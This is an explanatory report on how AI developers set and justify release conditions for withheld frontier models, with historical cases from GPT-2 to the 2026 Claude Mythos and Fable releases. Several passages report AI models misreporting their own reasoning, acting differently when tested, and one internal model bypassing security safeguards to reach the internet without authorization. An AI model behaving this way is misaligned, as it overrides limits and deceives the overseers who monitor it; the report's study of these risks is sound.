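# Release conditions for withheld AI models under competitive pressure

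## What is a withheld model, and what is a release condition?

A withheld model is a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has decided not to offer to the general public for now, usually because the developer thinks it is too dangerous. Developers usually say they will release the model, or one of similar ability, when it is safe to do so. A release condition is a stated fact that must be true before the developer gives more people access. The developer loses business while it waits, because other companies are finishing their own models. This raises the questions of what a developer should promise when it withholds a model, and how outsiders can judge whether a later release was justified or the developer gave in to competition.

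This report is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, explaining a virology paper and drafting a contract. Its core is its weights, the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies compete at this level. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, also build large models.

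### Degrees of access

A developer has many options between giving nobody access to a model and giving everyone access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. Four of these levels matter most for a dangerous model.

The narrowest level of access is internal deployment, in which only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Trusted access is limited to vetted users, often with fewer restrictions than the public version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, describes a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and security professionals apply for the one that suits their work. General release makes a model available to any paying or registered user, but the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. At the widest level,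 the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In a staged release, the developer moves through these levels gradually, by model size, user group or feature.

General release of a dangerous model depends on safeguards, the measures that lower the risk of a deployed model. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, as well as external measures such as account checks, monitoring and misuse classifiers, which are separate models that detect dangerous requests or answers and block or reroute them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public form, Claude Fable 5, reroutes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. The other form, Claude Mythos 5, went to a small vetted group with some of those safeguards lifted. A model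 can therefore be on general release and under trusted access at the same time, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has been released without asking which safeguards came with it.

Safeguards of this kind don't stop all misuse, and strict filters also obstruct legitimate users. Bengio and colleagues rate input and output filters as very effective against misuse, but they also cite an exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Anthropic told Axios that Fable 5 would at first divert some legitimate scientific and security work. This problem is hard to avoid in cybersecurity, because someone fixing a flaw asks much the same questions as someone trying to exploit it.

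A developer can reverse every step except the publication of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes what the researcher Shevlane calls structured access, in which users reach the model only through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. The developer can also repair a faulty safeguard for all users at once. None of this works for weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined users can find the files elsewhere, and a modest amount of further training removes the safeguards. Revoking access may not undo its consequences either. For example, an attacker who has used a public model to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) keeps the exploit after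 the developer closes the account.

### Why developers withhold models

The most obvious worry is misuse. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as the people who fix the flaws, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In biology, the fear is that a model could take the place of an expert adviser and so allow more people to make a weapon. The evidence often fails to rule out this danger without showing that it exists. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

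A model may also act against its developer's instructions. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at the two companies as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources said some of these models gave misleading accounts of their own reasoning, which weakens one of the main methods of monitoring them. A misuse classifier offers limited protection here because the danger does not start with a user's request.

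Theft of the weights is a third concern, though a slightly odd reason for withholding a model, because a withheld model's weights still sit on the developer's servers. A thief gets the model without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft up to December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. Withholding may reduce the number of machines that hold a copy, but it also makes each copy more valuable. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* made this point about Mythos Preview, arguing that the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights had just risen significantly. The danger of theft is an argument for better security before training begins. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that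 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off the company's next training run in November 2026, partly to improve the protection of its weights.

### What withholding leaves in place

Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risks of deploying it internally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Mills also attributes the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

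Internal use can be riskier than public use in some respects. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that models inside a company often run in a different configuration, with privileged access and on high-stakes work. They also lack outside scrutiny, so the public may never hear of misbehavior that people would notice in a public product and that would often prompt the company to respond. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers increasingly use their strongest models for AI research. A withheld model can therefore help build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic has begun to experiment with slowing this process. Lotz reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

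A developer that keeps a model in-house for a year and uses it every day considerably reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders, but does much less to reduce the risks of loss of control, theft or misuse by its own staff.

### Why developers want to release them

Revenue is the obvious motive for releasing a model. Training is expensive, and developers charge the most for their newest models. Axios reported that Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models. Trusted access brings in some money, but from far fewer customers. Customers who cannot buy the best model from one developer may buy from another, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its pause in November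 2026. One day's trading is thin evidence, but it suggests that waiting does not always hurt a developer commercially.

Staff give a company reasons both to release a model and to withhold it. Researchers tend to want their work used, and a company that falls behind may struggle to hire them. But Mills also found employees at the leading companies who feared that executives would put profits before safety.

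Developers also want influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially can force its rivals to compete on safety, whereas abstaining would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The argument has some merit, since a company without customers has little influence on industry standards. But it supports staying near the frontier in almost any circumstances, so it gives little help in deciding whether to withhold a particular model.

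The most respectable reason to release a model is that it benefits users, and delay harms people if the benefits are as large as developers expect. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. More immediately, a model that finds security flaws lets defenders fix them. Withholding also concentrates power, a tension that Solaiman places at the center of every release decision. Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that Mythos Preview had given Anthropic, a private company, powerful means of attack against almost every well-known piece of software.

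### Four kinds of release condition

Release conditions differ in the sort of fact they name. The examples below are invented, to keep them short.

| Condition on | Example | Who mainly determines whether it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "We will release the model when outside testers have spent 1,000 hours failing to defeat its safeguards." | The developer, which builds the safeguards and often chooses the test |
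| Time | "We will not release the model before March 1." | Nobody |
| The world | "We will release the model when the major operating systems have patched the flaws it found." | Defenders and other third parties |
| Rivals | "We will release the model when a competitor has released one of equal ability." | Competitors |

A release condition based on evidence stays closest to the reason for withholding a model, provided that it names a measure. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that general access to models like Mythos Preview would need "highly robust safeguards", which, to its knowledge, no developer yet had. This condition is based on evidence but names no test or score, so Anthropic decides when the safeguards are robust enough. A release date is easy for anyone to check, but it has no necessary connection to the danger. Its value depends on what people do with the time,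 so a developer might prefer to name what it is waiting for, such as patches. However, nobody has a full count of which systems still lack them.

Conditions on rivals are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. If an equally dangerous model is already on sale, withholding a second one may protect few people. But a condition on rivals can be met while the original danger is unchanged. Release under such a condition is therefore close to capitulation, which means releasing a model because of what rivals have done although the stated reason for withholding it still holds. A developer that announced the condition in advance has at least been open about it, whereas a developer that announced a condition on evidence and then cites its rivals as the reason for release has changed its terms.

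### If-then commitments

Developers set some release conditions before a model exists. Most leading developers have a safety policy, a set of published rules for handling severe risks; Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). These policies center on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place and will delay deployment or development until it does.

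A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In the paper's example, the threshold is the ability to guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model reaches this threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer can do neither, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

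Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and compare how many in each group built a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators substitute harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, sets of questions that are strictly easier than building a weapon. A model that fails the easier test would probably fail the harder one, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous, so a careful developer leaves a buffer and acts when results show the model nearing the threshold. To test the "then" half, a red team (people hired to attack the system) tries to get the forbidden advice from the model, and the safeguards count as sufficient only if the team fails.

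The "if" half thus specifies when a developer should withhold a model, and the "then" half is a release condition on evidence. Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether such capabilities are imminent can still agree on what should happen if they arrive. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* records that 16 developers signed commitments at the May 2024 summit, including a pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The details vary widely between companies. In the policies that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026, a "High" rating at Meta meant no release, whereas at OpenAI it meant that the model needed safeguards and security controls.

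A developer may find an early promise far less attractive once its model is finished and rivals are selling theirs, which economists call time inconsistency. The tests are also becoming less dependable, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that even a well-documented argument for a model's safety cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. The developer also sets its own threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that judgment before release.

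## How did earlier decisions to withhold models end?

Developers began withholding models years before any of them had a safety policy. The best documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in full that November. Four later cases are well known: OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, Google's conversational model LaMDA, Anthropic's first Claude, and an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that OpenAI delayed in 2025. All five cases ended in release. They differ in the reason the developer gave, whether it said in advance what would have to change before release, what its rivals did in the meantime, and how it explained the release.

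### The announcement of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019) described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset.

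OpenAI stated no release condition. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

The next day, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated how long it would take others to copy GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that a copy would take 80 graphics processors running for a month and cost about $50,000 in rental fees, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months. He thought the delay would give people time to prepare but would not stop a foreign government with $100,000 to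 spend on disinformation. Withholding the model would also keep it from small organizations that might help with defense. Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should release it.

### Four sizes in nine months

In May, OpenAI began calling its approach "staged release". The sizes and months below come from OpenAI's own report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models.

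| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main argument for the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers can experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many others can already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | No misuse found so far, and several good uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | Hardly more convincing than the August model, and useful for research on detection |

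In its May post, OpenAI listed the factors behind the decision, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, evidence of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to replicate the model. It did not say how much weight each factor carried or what finding would be decisive.

In February, OpenAI was withholding the full model and had no plan to release it. By August, it planned to release the model within a few months unless a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, gave it reason to reconsider. This was a condition for stopping the release, so OpenAI would now need a reason to delay further.

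### What the partners found

Four research partners had access to the unreleased model. Cornell University studied how easily its text deceived people, and the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognize the model's writing after someone fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on specialized texts.

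At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news articles. In one group, 72 percent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects the model working with a human editor. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

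The work on detection was also discouraging. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. At 95 percent accuracy, a detector mislabels 50,000 of every million texts.

OpenAI said in August that the research on persuasion had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but in the same post it released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI had looked for malicious use of the smaller models and found none, while developers were already using them to complete code and correct grammar. OpenAI gave this evidence of actual use more weight than its partners' findings about how GPT-2 could be misused.

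### Copies and rivals

Other developers at first followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news, and initially kept its largest versions private. But their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), argued that releasing such models was critical, because Grover was also good at detecting machine-written news. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

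Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would release it on July 1. The project had taken about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, plus free computing from Google. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes his essays at length, describes how he invited objections and then dropped the plan. He was convinced by the argument that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should be used to respecting one another's requests for delay. An hour's conversation with OpenAI did not convince him. He gave up little by not releasing his copy, because it turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already published.

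The restraint ended in late August, when two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model within days of OpenAI's third release. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, in line with Howard's estimate, and noted that the two students had no previous experience in language modeling. They argued that many others could do the same, and that models of this kind were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details but failed.

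The software company Salesforce followed in September by releasing CTRL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters. By then Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion, and OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. So anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size well before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

### The last step

OpenAI released the full model on November 5, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). One reason was another survey by the Cornell team, in which people rated the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the August model 6.72 and the May model 6.07. OpenAI concluded that the full model's writing was only slightly more credible than the August model's. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and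 that motivated people could build such models themselves. It hoped that publishing the weights would help researchers learn to detect the model's output.

A weakness of the score comparison is that OpenAI measured the full model against one it had released only weeks before. That earlier release had brought the larger rise, from 6.07 to 6.72. When a developer compares each version only with the previous one, increases that each look small can add up to a large one.

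OpenAI said it was completing its "original staged release plan" so that the field would have a full example to study, although the February announcement had contained no such plan. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but did not give this as its reason. OpenAI had listed replication by others as a factor since May, and some researchers thought the copies had made further withholding pointless. Because OpenAI had never said what evidence would be enough for release, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence or the copies had prompted it.

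### Was the danger exaggerated?

By Howard's account, many academic researchers complained from the start that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention. The way OpenAI announced the model added to the suspicion. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* described how selected journalists received the material early, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. This is ordinary practice, but it produced a wave of simultaneous stories about an AI too dangerous to release. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that a few journalists had been able to use the full model before OpenAI published its research, and that one of the resulting headlines was about bracing for "the robot apocalypse".

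A more serious objection came from the researcher Delip Rao, whom Gizmodo quoted as saying that OpenAI had called the model too dangerous without much thought or experimentation. He had a point, since the February announcement listed hypothetical misuses and the partners' measurements came only later.

The online magazine The Gradient printed an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and then a reply defending OpenAI. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Howard, who also defended OpenAI, thought the academics had missed why the model mattered. Every layperson he spoke to was amazed by it, and in the history of technology, showing that something can be done at all has often been the hard part.

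Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. His argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so it would justify withholding almost any model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, argued that staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but gave later developers an option to consider.

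The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left the company, replied that no such belief had played a part and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Brundage was more worried that the new account would lead the company to keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

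Clark, by then at Anthropic, was more self-critical. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his view that well-founded forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity. This seems fair in the case of GPT-2, since the lack of visible misuse suggests that OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger. The company's concern may still have been sincere, even if it also enjoyed the publicity.

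### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on April 6, 2022. It feared deceptive pictures, harassment and sexual or violent content, so it began with a small group of trusted users and put everyone else on a waitlist. It said it would add people as it learned more and gained confidence in its safeguards, but it did not specify a measure for deciding when to do so.

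On July 20, 2022, OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waitlist for its image model DALL-E 2. Midjourney, a rival image service, had opened to the public about a week earlier. The start-up Stability AI caused a larger shock on August 22 by publishing the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model of broadly similar ability with a safety filter that users could easily switch off.

OpenAI dropped the DALL·E 2 waitlist on September 28. It credited stronger filters, new methods of detecting misuse and what it had learned from real use, and did not mention competitors. The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had been widening access since the spring and had begun inviting a million people before Stable Diffusion appeared. But after Stable Diffusion's release in August, the waitlist could do less to prevent abuse, because someone who wanted to make abusive images no longer needed DALL·E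 2. The waitlist mostly held up people who would have accepted OpenAI's rules.

### LaMDA and Claude before ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google and Anthropic both had chatbots that the general public could not use.

Google presented LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. It warned that such models can absorb biases, repeat hateful speech and spread misleading information. It said it was working to reduce these risks, but not how much it had to reduce them before release. From August 2022 it let small groups try a few narrow demonstrations. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Google executives had told staff the company must move more cautiously than a start-up, because false answers would do more harm to its reputation than to a start-up's.

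That caution did not last long. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. On February 6 Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a lighter version of LaMDA. Google opened a waitlist in the United States and Britain on March 21 and removed it on May 10. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would use outside feedback and internal tests to make sure Bard's answers met a high standard, so testing was to continue alongside the release.

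Bloomberg reported in April that staff who reviewed Bard's risks had judged it not ready, and that the head of their group had overruled them. She replied that she had passed their concerns on to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. This is the closest of the five cases to giving in to competitive pressure. Google had feared false answers, and its first advertisement for Bard included one about the James Webb Space Telescope.

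Anthropic disclosed only in March 2023, in a statement of its views on safety, that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Businesses could apply for access from March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and the public in the United States and Britain could use Claude 2 from July 11.

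Anthropic's explanation is fairly consistent. If the danger of releasing Claude was that it would set off a race, ChatGPT removed much of that danger by starting the race first. It did not similarly weaken Google's reason for waiting, which was the fear of false answers. However, Anthropic had not published in advance that it would release Claude once a race had begun, so nobody outside the company could have held it to that condition.

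### OpenAI's open-weight model

In March 2025 OpenAI said it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release in June, saying the research team had made an unexpected discovery and needed more time, a reason unrelated to safety. On July 11, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He gave no new date and stressed that weights cannot be withdrawn once published.

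OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on August 5, with a paper on its tests. To imitate a determined attacker, OpenAI's researchers had trained the larger version further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Even then, it stayed below the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. The researchers also compared it with open-weight models from Chinese developers and found that it added little to the biological capabilities already available to anyone.

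This is the clearest of the five cases, because OpenAI named the missing evidence, gathered it and published the result. Altman had not said what result the tests had to produce, but the threshold had been in OpenAI's policy since April. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive, because Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay.

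### The cases compared

| Model | Reason for withholding | Condition stated in advance | What rivals did before general release | Explanation at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, abuse, spam | None, only a review after six months | Brown students and Salesforce published models of similar size | Little added risk, no strong evidence of misuse |
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Deceptive and abusive images | Growing confidence in safeguards, with no measure | Midjourney opened; Stability AI published Stable Diffusion | Better filters, lessons from use |
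| LaMDA, released as Bard (2021–2023) | Bias, hateful speech, false answers | Lower risk, with no measure | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Feedback and tests would raise quality |
| Claude (2022–2023) | Fear of speeding up AI progress | None in public | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Smaller gap to the best public models |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Release of weights is irreversible | Completion of further safety tests | Chinese developers published strong open-weight models | Below OpenAI's own threshold, little added risk |

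Of the five models, gpt-oss is the only one whose developer named in advance a specific condition for release. The developers of DALL·E 2 and LaMDA said what they wanted to improve but not how much improvement would be enough, and those of GPT-2 and Claude stated no condition. In all five cases the public could get something comparable from another developer before general release, but only Anthropic gave rivals' progress as its main reason for releasing.

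The order of events alone does not show that rivals forced all five releases. Apart from gpt-oss, the delays lasted between about six months and two years, and the field moves so fast that another developer will usually have released a similar model by then, whatever the first developer's motives. The order suggests competitive pressure only when other evidence supports that reading, as it does for Bard.

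Five cases, three of them from OpenAI, are too few to support a general rule, and the models withheld in 2026 are far more capable. The selection is also biased, because releases attract more attention than models that remain withheld. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a predecessor of LaMDA, and said it might make the model available to researchers in the coming months, but it never did. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but had still not released it widely a year later. These two models are known because their developers chose to announce them. If Anthropic had decided in 2023 not to release the first Claude, outsiders might never have learned of the decision.

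## What did labs promise when they withheld models in 2026?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and in the same post declined to offer it to the public. OpenAI had similarly withheld GPT-2 seven years earlier, but Anthropic had stronger evidence that its model was dangerous, gave many more outsiders access to it, and described more fully what it would need before a wider release. Sixty-three days after the announcement, Anthropic released a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. By the end of November, Anthropic was again holding models back at several stages of development, and OpenAI was warning that its releases might slow down.

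### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. In its April announcement, Anthropic reported that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), nearly all without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times.

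Outsiders could check much of this. The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had already fixed these flaws, so Anthropic could publish the details. For many flaws not yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but any change to the document would change the hash, so once Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can confirm that it already had them in April. Anthropic also issued a model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling.

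Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Its 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By June about 150 organizations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

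The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Early access gave them a defender window, a period in which defenders have a model and the general public, including attackers, does not. Anthropic did not set a length for this window. It wrote that securing the world's software might take years, and that AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. If both forecasts were right, attackers would have comparable models long before defenders finished. Some of the partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build large models, so withholding Mythos Preview from the public did not keep it from Anthropic's competitors.

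### What Anthropic said about wider release

Anthropic wrote in the announcement, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but gave an "eventual goal" of enabling users to deploy "Mythos-class models", meaning models of similar ability, safely and at scale. To do that, it wrote, it needed to make progress on cybersecurity and other safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce and improve new safeguards with an upcoming model in its weaker Opus series, where mistakes would do less harm.

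This commits Anthropic to less than it may seem. "Do not plan" describes an intention, which can change. The refusal also applies only to one named model, while the goal is for a whole class, so Anthropic could release a successor without breaking its word.

| What Anthropic said in April | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| It did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview | Whether that model went on sale, but not how much a successor differed from it |
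| It needed safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Whether the safeguards held up after release, but not whether they had met a standard beforehand, since Anthropic named none |
| It would first try new safeguards with an Opus model | Whether such a model came out, but not every failure that Anthropic found in the safeguards |
| It would report within 90 days on lessons learned and flaws fixed | Whether a report appeared by July 6 |

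The 90-day report was the only item with a deadline, and Anthropic did not make release depend on it. Fable 5 came out four weeks before the report was due. Anthropic had given an interim figure by then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that by May 22 Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in what Anthropic considered the world's most systemically important software. Attackers can exploit a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so the number of completed repairs would better indicate whether the public was ready for such a model than the number of flaws found.

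### The release of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. Many reports treated this as a reversal. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) included a caption saying that Anthropic had initially deemed the model too dangerous to release. Axios pointed out that Anthropic had regarded all existing safeguards as insufficient less than three months before it offered a public version.

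Anthropic kept to the letter of its April statement because it did not release the April model, Mythos Preview. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as an upgrade to that model. But Anthropic also described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. If Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release without better safeguards, so was its successor.

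The case for release therefore depends on the safeguards. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers rerouted requests, and users see a message about the switch. The rerouting covers hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Rerouting is gentler than refusal because a user with an innocent question still gets an answer from a capable model.

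Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a slightly misleading headline. The model still has those capabilities, but safeguards restrict users' access to them. Someone who gets a dangerous request past the classifiers reaches the stronger model.

### What had changed since April

Anthropic explained that it had spent the intervening months improving its safeguards, and PYMNTS quoted the company as saying they were "now robust enough for a general release". In April it had planned to refine new safeguards on an Opus model first. Its second-best model was Opus 4.6 in April and Opus 4.8 by June, which is consistent with that plan but does not show how well the safeguards worked.

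The most prominent figure in the launch post does not show this either. Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, which describes the burden on users. The April statement was about blocking dangerous outputs, so the relevant measure is the share of dangerous requests that get through. In the system card (another name for a model card) published with the release, Anthropic warned that the precautions were not perfect, according to *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI. The same article noted that independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were not yet available.

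Part of the change was a decision about how many false alarms to accept. A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score that triggers the safeguard. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that it would reduce the false alarms later. A developer willing to inconvenience some customers can therefore release a model sooner. This seems reasonable if the cautious setting does stop the dangerous requests.

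According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also changed how it handled business customers' data for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of at least equal ability. It would keep the data for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity, and would not use it for training. Stored records let a developer spot abuse that a single request wouldn't reveal, such as an attack split into many innocent-looking steps.

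The new model was also much cheaper to use. Anthropic had priced Mythos Preview, once the free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output.

### What rivals had released

Competitive pressure explains the June release less clearly than it explains Google's release of Bard. OpenAI also had models for cybersecurity work at the time, but it restricted them to selected users. Among models open to the public, Fable 5 debuted at the top of the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the next-best model, four points behind, was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. By this measure, no competitor's public model had overtaken Opus 4.8.

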